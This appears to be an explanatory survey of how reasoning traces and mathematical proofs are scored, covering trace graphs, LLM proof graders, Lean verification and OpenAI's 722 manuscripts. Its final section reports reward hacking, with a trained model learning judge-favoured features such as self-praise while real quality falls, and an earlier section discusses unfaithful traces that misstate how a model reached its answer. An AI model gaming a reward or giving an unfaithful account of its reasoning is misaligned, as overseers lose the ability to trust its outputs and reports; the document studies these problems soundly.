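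The simplest programs split a reasoning trace into steps at every blank line or full stop. Others look for phrases that usually open a new step, such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Let me double-check". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) combine the two methods in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*. They split at blank lines, find the most frequent opening words across many traces, and use those words to split again.

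A language model then turns the steps into a graph, where each step is a node with arrows to the later steps that use it. An abandoned approach becomes a dead-end branch. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw the whole graph at once and colour the failed attempts pink. Zhang, Li and colleagues went through the steps in order and had a language model choose which earlier steps each one depends on.

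There is often no single right way to cut a reasoning trace into steps, since two neighbouring sentences may be separate steps or parts of one calculation. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, compared their phrase-based program's cuts with GPT-5 Mini's on 545 traces. The two matched on 91.5% of the steps. Nearly all the other steps were too long because the program had missed a cut.

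### Three measures on a ten-step trace

Here is a short trace, written for illustration, on whether n² + n + 41 is always prime. Each number counts as one word.

| Step | Text | Words | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | When n is 0, the value is 41, which is prime. | 11 | progress |
| 2 | When n is 1, the value is 43, also prime. | 10 | progress |
| 3 | Perhaps induction can prove that every single value is prime. | 10 | abandoned |
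| 4 | Each value exceeds the one before it by 2n. | 9 | abandoned |
| 5 | But adding 2n to a prime can give a composite number. | 11 | abandoned |
| 6 | Wait, let me recheck 43: no smaller prime divides it. | 10 | review |
| 7 | Instead, look for a value that has an obvious factor. | 10 | progress |
| 8 | When n is 40, the value is 1,681. | 8 | progress |
| 9 | That equals 41 times 41, so it is not prime. | 10 | progress |
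| 10 | Check: 41 times 40 is 1,640, and adding 41 gives 1,681. | 11 | review |

The trace length is 100 words. The other two measures are

review ratio = text in review steps / all text = 21/100 = 0.21

failed-step fraction = steps in abandoned branches / all steps = 3/10 = 0.30

Feng and colleagues measure length and review ratio in characters, because models divide text into tokens in different ways.

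A missed boundary between steps affects the three measures differently. If the program joins steps 3 and 4, the failed-step fraction drops to 2/9, or 0.22, but the length stays the same. If it joins steps 9 and 10 and labels the result as progress, the review ratio drops to 0.10. Scores from different programs are therefore not directly comparable. For example, Zhang, Li and colleagues merge any unbranched run of steps into one node, so the whole induction attempt would count as one node.

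Even when a trace is split in the right places, the pieces can be mislabelled. Feng and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick label each piece of text as progress or review, and checked its labels against their own on 30 traces. The two sets of labels matched on 89% of the text, but the researchers classified 64% of it as review and the model only 55%. An error of this size does little harm if it is similar in every trace, but it could distort a comparison between two models if one of them re-checks its work in words that the labelling model tends not to recognize as review.

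"Failed" here means abandoned, even if the step is true. Steps 4 and 5 in the example are both true but belong to the abandoned branch, and the model was right to give up on induction after them. A trace that followed Answer B, the false induction proof, from start to finish would have 63 words, a review ratio of 0 and a failed-step fraction of 0. If lower is better, the false proof scores better on all three measures than the trace that finds the counterexample.

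### Why difficulty confounds length

Suppose a model's traces for an easy question average 2,000 characters and 90% are correct, while its traces for a hard question average 10,000 characters and 30% are correct. Even if length is unrelated to correctness within each question, the longer traces in the combined data are mostly wrong because they tend to come from the hard question. Length then doesn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

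Feng and colleagues removed this effect by collecting 16 traces for every question. They subtracted the question's average length from the length of each trace, and the question's average accuracy from each result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). In the example, a correct 9,000-character trace for the hard question gets a length difference of −1,000 and a result difference of +0.7. They then correlated these differences across all questions except those that a model always or never answered correctly.

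This holds question difficulty fixed, but for most models the 16 traces came from four temperature settings, and temperature could affect both length and accuracy.

### Results for ten models

The September 2025 study covered 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. The ten models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and GPT-OSS-120B, all now old.

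For most models, shorter traces were more often correct than longer ones for the same question. Traces with less review were also more often correct, except for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in mathematics, where traces with more review were more often correct. A lower failed-step fraction correlated with higher accuracy for all ten models, in both mathematics and science. The correlations were clearest on hard mathematics problems. On easy ones, longer traces and more review correlated with higher accuracy for some DeepSeek models.

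These results don't show that longer reasoning causes errors. Feng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adding the word "Wait" to make a model continue improved its accuracy, and others in which the benefit shrank or reversed as "Wait" was added more times. Models may write more because they are stuck, in which case cutting the reasoning short would not help.

Each model contributed 4,800 mathematics traces, so even a weak correlation would be statistically significant. A second experiment better shows the practical value. Each model generated 64 answers to every GPQA Diamond question and to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. For each question, the researchers kept the answer whose trace had the lowest failed-step fraction. In the detailed results, this raised AIME accuracy by roughly 5–13% over a random choice, although the figure in the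 introduction is "up to 10%". Selecting by failed-step fraction also improved GPQA accuracy for every model, and it generally worked better than selecting by length or review ratio.

With 30 problems, a gain of 5 to 13 percentage points is one to four more correct answers. The study's error bars come from resampling the 64 answers, so they don't reflect how much the gain might change with other problems. The comparison also leaves out majority voting, an obvious alternative for anyone who already has 64 answers.

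This reranking shows only that the failed-step fraction predicts correctness, because choosing a trace doesn't change the trace. Feng and colleagues nevertheless describe it as causal evidence. The fraction might predict correctness partly because Claude recognised mistakes as it drew the graph and coloured those steps pink. Feng and colleagues reply that Claude had no access to the correct answers and was the weakest at mathematics of the models in the reranking.

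In a further test on older competition problems, choosing the Qwen answer with the shortest trace or the least review lowered accuracy to zero. The researchers suspect that Qwen had seen these problems in training. This explanation is unconvincing, because a memorised problem should if anything produce a short, correct answer. Faulty outputs, such as traces that broke off early, may also have caused the drop.

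### Removing failed branches

The third experiment did change the traces. The researchers took 240 traces with wrong answers, cut each one off just after a failed branch, and had the model continue from there eight times. They repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
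|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt still influences a model after the model abandons it. In three of the four rows, the summary preserved most of the gain, which suggests that showing the model the full text of the attempt does more harm than telling it that the attempt failed.

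Part of the gain may come from deleting any stretch of text and letting the model try again. Every one of these traces ended in a wrong answer, so their text is probably worse than what the model usually writes. Deleting an equally long stretch of successful steps would show how much of the improvement is specific to failed branches. The experiment also leaves out traces with correct answers, where a failed attempt may have taught the model what to avoid.

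### Typed dependency graphs

The failed-step fraction leaves out most of the graph. CoT2Graph, the method of Banfi and colleagues, also uses the kinds of connection between steps. The language model Llama 3.1 8B classifies every pair of steps by whether the later one follows from the earlier one, uses it as background, comments on it, checks or plans the reasoning, repeats it, or is unrelated to it. In the ten-step trace, step 9 follows from step 8, and step 6 checks step 2. Llama also rates the strength of each connection from 0 to 10, and the program merges steps that repeat each other.

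A graph neural network then uses the graph to predict whether the final answer is right. This small model computes a list of numbers for each node, updates each list using the nodes that point to that node, and averages the lists to make a single prediction. It uses the position of each step and the number, type and strength of its connections, but none of the words. Its developers trained it on traces whose answers were already marked right or wrong. The table compares its accuracy on GPQA with that of a prediction from trace length alone and that of an earlier method that turns traces into trees.

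| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

The gain over length was 3.4 to 7.8 percentage points. This test did not control for question difficulty, so the network may partly have learned to recognize traces for hard questions.

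The types of connection account for most of the gain. When the researchers kept the connections but hid their types, accuracy for the first model fell from 70.5% to 66.1%, almost the same as with length alone. Banfi and colleagues present the result as evidence that structure alone predicts correctness, but a language model assigned the types after reading the steps, so the labels give the network some information about what the steps mean. In a check of 95 connections, Llama's label matched the majority label from two people and another language model 85% of the time.

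A second test did compare answers to the same question. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote five answers to each of 600 general-knowledge and reasoning questions. A random choice was right 43.2% of the time, the best method that used no graph 51.6%, and CoT2Graph 54.5%. The researchers set aside 30% of the questions for testing. If the percentages refer to those 180 questions, CoT2Graph chose correctly on about five more questions than the best method without a graph.

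CoT2Graph is much worse at finding the step that went wrong. A version trained to classify individual steps recognised 66.5% of redundant steps but only 7.9% of steps containing a clear error. An incorrect calculation can occupy the same place in the graph as a correct one. Similarly, the false sentence in Answer B would probably go unnoticed, since Llama could easily label it as following from the sentences before it.

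### Style features and two sanity checks

Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, use no graph. Their score, TRACT, combines 11 simple features of ten traces for the same question. A higher score means that the model's answer is more likely to be wrong. Three of the features are:

- The share of steps that are no longer than the step before. In the ten-step trace this is true of six of the nine steps after the first, or 0.67.
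- The rate at which hedging words such as "perhaps" and "might" become more frequent as the trace goes on.
- The difference in vocabulary between the last steps of two traces, which is 1 minus the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in both. "The value is prime" and "The value is composite" share three of five words, so the difference is only 0.4, although the conclusions are opposite.

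The researchers suspected that many scores for reasoning traces depend on the final answer rather than the reasoning, so they devised two checks. The first, FORCE, replaces every final answer with the correct one but leaves the reasoning alone. The second, REMOVE, deletes the steps that announce the answer. In both cases the output keeps its original label, so a trace that follows Answer B still counts as wrong after FORCE changes its "yes" to "no". A score that measures the reasoning should still separate traces labeled correct from those labeled wrong.

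Several existing scores failed. RACE, which is meant to evaluate reasoning as well as answers, had an AUROC of 0.24 under FORCE and 0.59 under REMOVE for Gemma 3 27B on GPQA Diamond. A score based on semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.50 under FORCE throughout, because all the answers were the same.

TRACT changed little in most cases, largely because it deletes the steps that announce the answer before it computes anything. Its stability therefore isn't evidence that it detects bad reasoning. A word count of the reasoning would also pass both checks. Zollicoffer and colleagues call the checks necessary but not sufficient.

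The AUROC figures are more informative. TRACT's published results average 0.67 under FORCE and 0.68 under REMOVE across the 20 combinations of five models and four question sets. A simple baseline, the cosine similarity of the ten outputs' embeddings, averages 0.57 under both. With the answers removed, the two methods scored almost the same on mathematics (0.74 and 0.72), so most of TRACT's advantage comes from the other question sets.

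The study did not compare TRACT with length alone, even though several of TRACT's features measure length, including the average words per step and the number of steps in the longest trace. TRACT also gives one score to all ten traces for a question, so its AUROC comes from comparing different questions, and much of its success may come from detecting hard ones. The shared score also means that users can't use TRACT to pick the best of ten answers to a question.

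### Contradictions between neighbouring steps

Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, apply an entailment model to each sentence of an output and the next. For an output with n sentences,

local coherence = 1 − number of contradictory neighbouring pairs / (n − 1)

A ten-sentence trace has nine pairs of neighbouring sentences, so one contradiction gives a score of 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. An output with only one sentence automatically scores 1.

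This test needs far fewer comparisons than checking every pair of claims, but it misses contradictions between sentences further apart. It may also penalise a model for correcting itself. "The total is 12. No, the total is 14" contains a contradiction, but it is better than leaving the total wrong. Answer B has no neighbouring sentences that contradict each other, so it should get full marks.

The researchers applied the test to seven models on four question sets, which gave 28 averages. Across these averages, the correlation between local coherence and accuracy was −0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.44 to 0.29). Phi-2, a small model, had the lowest accuracy (43%) and the highest coherence (0.86), while Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy (78%) and a coherence of 0.84. These results don't show that the score predicts correctness better than guessing.

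Şenol and colleagues see this lack of correlation as a strength, because it suggests that the score measures something that accuracy doesn't. But a score that mostly reflected the entailment model's errors would also be uncorrelated with accuracy. Comparing the scores with people's judgments of the same traces could distinguish between these explanations, but the study doesn't include such a comparison. The averages are also little guide to single outputs, where contradictions might still be a useful warning.

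### Does the trace record how the model reached its answer?

All these scores evaluate what the model wrote, which may differ from how it arrived at the answer. A model might have memorized from its training data that n² + n + 41 is not prime at n = 40, and still write a trace in which it appears to search for a counterexample. The trace would be tidy and correct but would misdescribe where the answer came from. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

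Şenol and colleagues cite several studies that found traces to be unfaithful. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues showed that traces often do not reflect the model's actual decision process. Turpin and colleagues found in the same year that explanations can be logically coherent but not match what led to the answer. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes a trace reflects the model's reasoning.

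In the branch experiment, changing the text of a trace changed how often the model reached the right answer, which suggests that traces affect the answer. But a trace can affect the answer and still omit other things that influenced it.

Unfaithful traces do the most harm when someone uses a score to explain or audit a decision. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a model rejected a loan application because of the applicant's neighbourhood. A high coherence score can't rule this out, since the model may have based its decision on the neighbourhood and then written a consistent argument about income. For the same reason, a well-organised trace is weak evidence that the model used a sound method that will work on other questions.

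A reasoning trace doesn't have to be faithful to help predict whether an answer is correct. If traces with many abandoned steps tend to end in wrong answers, a user can prefer traces with fewer, even if they don't reflect how the model reached its answers. This works only as long as the relationship holds, and training on the score may break it. Checking an argument on its merits doesn't require faithfulness either, because a written proof is valid or invalid regardless of how the model found it.

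## Scoring the rigor of a proof

Proofs are the clearest test of a rigor score, because style doesn't affect whether a proof is valid. People may never agree on whether an essay is well reasoned, but a single counterexample refutes a false proof. Answer B, the false proof about primes, fails at n = 40, so we can tell without surveying readers that any rigor score ranking it above the one-line Answer A is wrong.

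Many competition problems state the result and ask only for the proof, so there is no final answer to mark. A person or a program has to check the steps.

### Marking a proof from 0 to 7

Leading mathematics competitions mark each proof from 0 to 7. The grader usually has a reference solution, which is a correct proof to compare with, and a marking scheme, which divides the seven points among the steps. Here is a scheme for the question about primes, written for illustration, with Answer A as the reference solution:

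- Points: 4 for naming a value of n that makes n² + n + 41 composite, and 3 for showing that the result is composite, for example by factorizing it.
- No credit: the answer "no" without an argument, or examples where the formula does give a prime.
- Deductions: 1 point off if the counterexample is right but its factorization contains a slip.

Answer A gets 7. The damaged version from the earlier test, which ends in 41 × 43, gets 6. Answer B gets 0 because it gives no counterexample, and an answer can't make partial progress towards proving a false statement.

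A careful grader would also look for the first unjustified step in Answer B. The equation f(n) = f(n − 1) + 2n follows from simple algebra. The next sentence contains the first gap, because it asserts without a reason that f(n − 1) is larger than 2n. This gap is harmless, since the difference is n² − 3n + 41, or (n − 1.5)² + 38.75, which is always positive. The answer then claims, also without a reason, that "a number built in this way has no factors other than 1 and itself". This claim is false, and the whole proof depends on it. Neither claim is justified in the answer, so the grader has to work out which gap matters.

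A badly designed scheme can reward a false proof. If it gave 1 point for a base case and 2 for linking f(n) to f(n − 1), Answer B would get 3 points. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a competition scheme that avoids this by giving no points for base cases or for just mentioning induction.

### How closely ProofGrader matches experts

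In October 2025, Ma and colleagues tested how well language models can mark proofs. They collected 145 problems from six competitions and had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each write a proof for every problem, 435 in all. Gemini wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions. Five people with experience of high-level competitions then marked the proofs, using the schemes only as a guide so that they could credit valid proofs by other methods.

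The table shows how six models did when they marked each proof once. The error is the average distance between the model's mark and the expert's, and the bias is the average amount by which the model's mark exceeded the expert's.

| Grader | Error, no materials | Error, reference and scheme | Bias, no materials | Bias, reference and scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 0.96 | +0.92 | −0.01 |
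| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.06 | +1.03 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.34 | +1.50 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.37 | +1.57 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 1.36 | +2.58 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.20 | +2.61 | +1.82 |

The experts' average mark was about 2.4, so a program that gave every proof 0 would have an average error of about 2.4. Without the reference solution or the scheme, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o had larger average errors than that. Having both helped every model, and most of the improvement came from the scheme.

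Stronger graders were less generous and could use the scheme more flexibly. The most accurate grader, o3, did best when its instructions allowed it to give equal credit for a different valid method. Gemini and o4-mini did better when told to follow the scheme literally.

ProofGrader, the researchers' final method, gives o3 the reference solution and the scheme, has it mark each proof five times, and takes the median. Its error was 0.926, compared with an average of 0.981 for the five separate runs, and 77.7% of its marks were within one point of the expert's. For the 41% of proofs that more than one expert marked, the experts were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

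ProofGrader used the same marking schemes as the experts, so it might do worse elsewhere. When the researchers replaced these schemes with newly generated ones, the error of a single o3 run rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20. The experts could also look at an AI-generated judgment before choosing a mark, which may have brought some of their marks closer to the models'.

The error also depends on the proofs. ProofGrader's error was only 0.43 on 72 proofs by two much smaller models, but about 70% of those proofs deserved 0. A program that always gave 0 would have had an error of 0.85. Without the materials, o3's error on these proofs was 1.76, about twice the program's.

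Ma and colleagues also tested whether ProofGrader could pick out good proofs. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025. Experts gave the proofs that ProofGrader marked highest an average mark of 4.14, compared with 4.62 for the best available proofs. When o3 only labelled proofs correct or incorrect, the proofs it chose averaged 2.48, partly because it could not rank proofs with the same label.

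### Why ProofGrader gives wrong proofs too many points

ProofGrader's mark was more than one point too high for 10.8% of the proofs and more than one point too low for 12.2%. The researchers read 50 proofs where at least two of the five runs were off by two points or more. Some proofs that ProofGrader marked too high closely followed the structure of the marking scheme, with the expected sections and lemmas, but their central claim was false. In one, o3 rewrote a key condition incorrectly and concluded that a range of values always satisfied it.

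In other cases, ProofGrader treated a fatal error as a missing explanation. For example, a proof by DeepSeek-R1 depended on an expression never being negative, although it is negative for some values. A grader could make the same mistake with Answer B by treating its false sentence as a true one that only needs another line of argument.

Polished technical language also made errors harder for the grader to catch, especially without a reference solution. Without the reference materials, o3 gave 7 points to a proof of a 2022 Putnam competition problem. With them, it found that a crucial inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. Of the 20 largest disagreements of this kind, 16 involved sophisticated-looking proofs with a fundamental logical error.

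Some marks were too low because ProofGrader penalized a failed first attempt that came before a correct proof. An expert would normally mark only the final argument. ProofGrader also sometimes deducted points twice for the same mistake or required justification for trivial steps.

### Wrong proofs that closely resemble right ones

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) created wrong proofs designed to look right. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, choosing how many points the errors should lower the score by. One problem asks for a proof that all the digits of nᵏ are large in base 2n. A faulty version checks the last k digits but doesn't say that there are no others, which loses one point. Other planted errors include wrong constructions and theorems used where they don't apply.

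Two experts marked the resulting 48 proofs. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a seven-point difference counts 49 times as much as a one-point difference. The experts' kappa was 0.76. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

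None of the 20 models in the study reached 0.70, a guideline for acceptable automatic scoring in education. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came closest, at 0.69, when the researchers averaged 16 of its marks. The study used 48 proofs of only six problems, so the difference between 0.69 and 0.76 could be due to chance, but most models scored much lower. The table gives average results for single marks.

| Grader | Kappa, with reference and scheme | Kappa, without | Bias, with | Bias, without |
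|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | 0.46 | +1.5 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | +1.9 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | +1.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.18 | +2.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.04 | +3.1 | +0.8 |

The best graders reasoned at length before giving a mark. Switching off DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reasoning lowered its kappa from 0.63 to 0.23 and changed its marks from 0.6 points too low on average to 2.1 points too high.

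Ospanov and colleagues report that three models they call small, Qwen3-8B, GPT-5 mini and Kimi-K2.5, graded worse when given the reference solution and marking scheme. They suggest that a small model matches the wording of the proof to each line of the scheme and awards most of the points. A proof with one planted error still matches nearly every line, so it would still get most of the points. All three models gave higher marks when they had the scheme, which supports this explanation.

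This finding needs confirmation. GPT-5 mini's kappa differed by less than it usually varied from run to run. Size also can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi-K2.5 is far larger than Qwen3-8B. In the study by Ma and colleagues, even weak graders did better with the materials. The type of proof may explain the difference. On Ma and colleagues' proofs, Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning switched off had a kappa of 0.70 with the materials and 0.47 without them. On proofs with planted errors, its kappa was 0.02 with the materials and 0.06 without them. But the 27-billion-parameter version, also without reasoning, did better with the materials on both kinds of proof.

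Ospanov and colleagues also tried MABGrader, in which a model first argues for each of the eight possible marks and then repeatedly rates how fair each mark is. Compared with a majority vote using ProofGrader's prompt, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.41 to 0.57, but left DeepSeek-V4-Flash's at 0.66. The abstract describes the average gain of 26.4% as an improvement over ProofGrader. But the original ProofGrader uses o3, and the paper compared the prompts on four other models, so the gain doesn't show that MABGrader beats the original.

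### Formal verification

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean is a widely used example. The author writes the exact statement and a proof, and Lean checks that every step follows from its definitions, axioms and rules of logic. Answer A fits on two lines:

```
theorem not_always_prime : ∃ n : ℕ, ¬ Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) :=
  ⟨40, by norm_num⟩
```

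The first line states that there is a whole number n for which f(n) is not prime. The second gives the number 40 and a command that does the arithmetic. Nobody could complete Answer B in Lean, because its conclusion is false and so has no valid proof. An author who tried would get stuck at the claim that f(n) has no other factors.

If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, barring a bug in the checker. Confident wording and a familiar structure can't make Lean accept a false step. Readers should still check that the author added no axioms and left no placeholders, since Lean allows both, though it warns about placeholders.

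Readers also have to check that the formal statement means what the author intended. Lean would accept a proof that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n below 40, which is true but doesn't answer the original question. Definitions can cause subtler problems. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem can also assume something impossible, such as that a number is both above 5 and below 3. Any conclusion follows from such an assumption, so the proof is valid but useless.

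Formal verification is an all-or-nothing test of rigor, and failure to complete a formal proof doesn't show that the original argument is wrong. Verification also checks only the formal version. If the author fixed an error while translating the proof into Lean, the error may remain in the written version.

Translating proofs into formal languages used to be the main obstacle. In 2025 Ma and colleagues called automatic translation brittle and extremely challenging. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that by August 2026 the company's model had produced a Lean proof for each of ten new results. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used existing ideas without properly citing them. Lean checks only whether a result follows from the axioms, so a Lean proof doesn't show that the result is new.

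### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. Many of the proofs have Lean versions. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* puts the share of main results with a formal proof at about 42%. If each family has one main result, about 216 have no formal proof.

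According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), OpenAI says that the results are at different stages of verification and that some of those without formal proofs may contain problems. The company plans to add more Lean proofs and to keep earlier versions public when it makes corrections. It consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the work, but the group did not endorse the proofs.

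Corrections began the next day. Techno-Science reports that OpenAI removed three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. These 17 are about 2.4% of the collection, but one day is far too short for experts to read hundreds of research papers, so the true share with errors may be much higher. Lean would reject a false step caused by a wrong sign.

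The collection includes claimed solutions to famous problems, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that mathematicians have not confirmed them. If a manuscript has a Lean proof, experts can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the claim. Otherwise, they have to check the whole argument, and the marking experiments give little evidence that a language model could do this for them. Those experiments used competition problems with known solutions, while a new theorem has no reference solution.

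### Arguments outside mathematics

Marking schemes transfer best to questions that experts have already answered, such as medical exam questions. Most real arguments come without a scheme or a reference solution. Ospanov and colleagues give peer review and open-ended scientific work as examples, and say that writing a good scheme without a reference solution is an unsolved problem. The closest evidence for how well models would grade such arguments is how well they grade proofs without these materials. Under that condition, no model in the olympiad study had a kappa above 0.53, and in the study by Ma and colleagues, o3 scored the weakest proofs 1.7 points too high on average.

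A score also needs a reliable standard to match. In the small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, annotators agreed only slightly more than they would by chance, and far less than the experts marking olympiad proofs. The two studies used different tasks and formulas, but the gap suggests that people find it much harder to agree on what counts as good legal reasoning than on what counts as a good proof.

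Formal verification works well for some software. A programmer can prove that a program meets a written specification, but people still have to check that the specification describes what they want. In other arguments, formal verification can check only the deductive part. Suppose a report argues that a bridge is safe because every cable passed the engineers' test and any cable that passes can carry the load. A proof assistant could confirm that the cables can carry the load if both claims are true. It couldn't confirm that the engineers tested every cable, that the test is a good one, or that the bridge has no other weak parts.

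Many good arguments aren't deductive. If a drug helped most patients in three large trials, we can reasonably expect it to help similar patients, but that conclusion could be false even if every premise is true. A checker that accepts only valid deductions would reject this argument along with a careless one based on a single patient. To tell them apart, a grader has to judge the strength of the evidence, which neither Lean nor the olympiad experiments test.

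## What happens when a model is selected or trained on the score

A score that tracks quality on existing outputs can stop tracking it once someone uses it to choose outputs or train a model. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge model's score as a sum:

score = quality + bias + noise

Bias is the part of the score that depends on features the judge happens to favour, such as length or a confident tone. Noise is the part that varies randomly from one rating to the next. Selecting or training a model on the score tends to increase whichever part is easiest to increase, which is often the bias.

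### A choice among four outputs

Suppose a model writes four outputs for the same prompt (all figures are invented):

| Output | Quality | Bias | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: correct and brief | 8 | 0 | −1 | 7 |
| X: correct, with a small gap | 6 | 1 | +1 | 8 |
| Y: partly wrong, long and confident | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Z: mostly wrong, long and confident | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Picking the highest-scoring output selects Y, which has the most bias. Its quality is 5, while a random pick would average 5.5. The score still contains some information, since its correlation with quality is 0.25 and discarding the lowest-scoring output would remove Z, the worst of the four.

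Noise matters more when there are many candidates. If 100 outputs were equally good and the noise were bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score would overstate that output's quality by about 2.5 points on average.

Training uses so many ratings that the noise mostly cancels out, but the bias remains. W, X, Y and Z then have average scores of 8, 7, 9 and 6. Developers usually also penalize a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best trade-off between the two:

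new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets training go further. If the model originally writes each of the four outputs a quarter of the time, the formula gives these averages:

| β | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 5.7 |
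| 0.5 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Close to 0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

At first the model mainly stops writing Z, which raises both average quality and the average score. Then it writes more Y and less W, and quality falls while the score keeps rising, so anyone tracking only the score would miss the decline.

Real training can also teach a model to write outputs it rarely wrote before. To improve a chemistry answer, the model may have to learn some chemistry, but it can add confident phrases without any new knowledge.

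### Adding a known bias on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody can observe quality and bias separately. To separate them, Wang, Hao and colleagues added a bias of their own. One judge rated each output against a rubric, while another looked for a particular feature and added 0.5 to the score if it was present. The features were certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. For each feature, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to follow instructions and to answer medical questions.

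In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature. The total score kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell, a sign of reward hacking. In the other two runs, the model never learned to do so, perhaps because it rarely used the feature at the start.

In six training runs, reward hacking began between step 68 and step 478. Early in training, the feature was about as common in good outputs as in bad ones in the three runs where hacking began by step 116, and less common in good outputs in the three where it began after step 300. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because training reinforces any feature that often accompanies good answers. By this logic, a model should quickly learn to exploit a bias towards length, since thorough answers tend to be long.

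The harm varied with the bias. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model scored 42.8 before training. It scored 47.4 after training without an added bias, 44.4 with the bias towards certain words and 36.1 with the bias towards self-praise. Training on a biased score can therefore still improve a model, but less than training on a cleaner one would.

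### Text generators that win on perplexity

Selecting on a score can cause problems even without training on it, as research on diffusion language models shows. These models repeatedly refine a whole passage, and researchers often compare them by generative perplexity, the perplexity of their output under another model, typically GPT-2 Large.

*UNIFUSION* (2026), which introduces one such model, gives an example of how this ranking can fail:

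| Generator | Generative perplexity | Word entropy (nats) | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDD | 60.0 | 5.01 | Repetitive fragments |
| UNIFUSION | 97.8 | 5.26 | Readable sentences |
| DiffuGPT, few refinement steps | 494.5 | 5.51 | Resembles noise |

Selecting for the lowest perplexity would pick the repetitive fragments, and for the highest entropy, the noise. UNIFUSION's developers chose these samples, so the table illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs.

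Researchers often reject generators whose entropy is suspiciously low. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) tested this safeguard with programs that contain no trained model and produce nonsense by design. On two standard datasets, the programs reached record-low perplexity with normal entropy. He et al. had already shown that nonsense can have low perplexity, but these programs also passed the entropy check.

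Using both scores doesn't solve the problem, because neither measures meaning. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* argues that the number of predictable but poor texts is enormous. Any search for low perplexity can therefore succeed in many ways without improving the writing.

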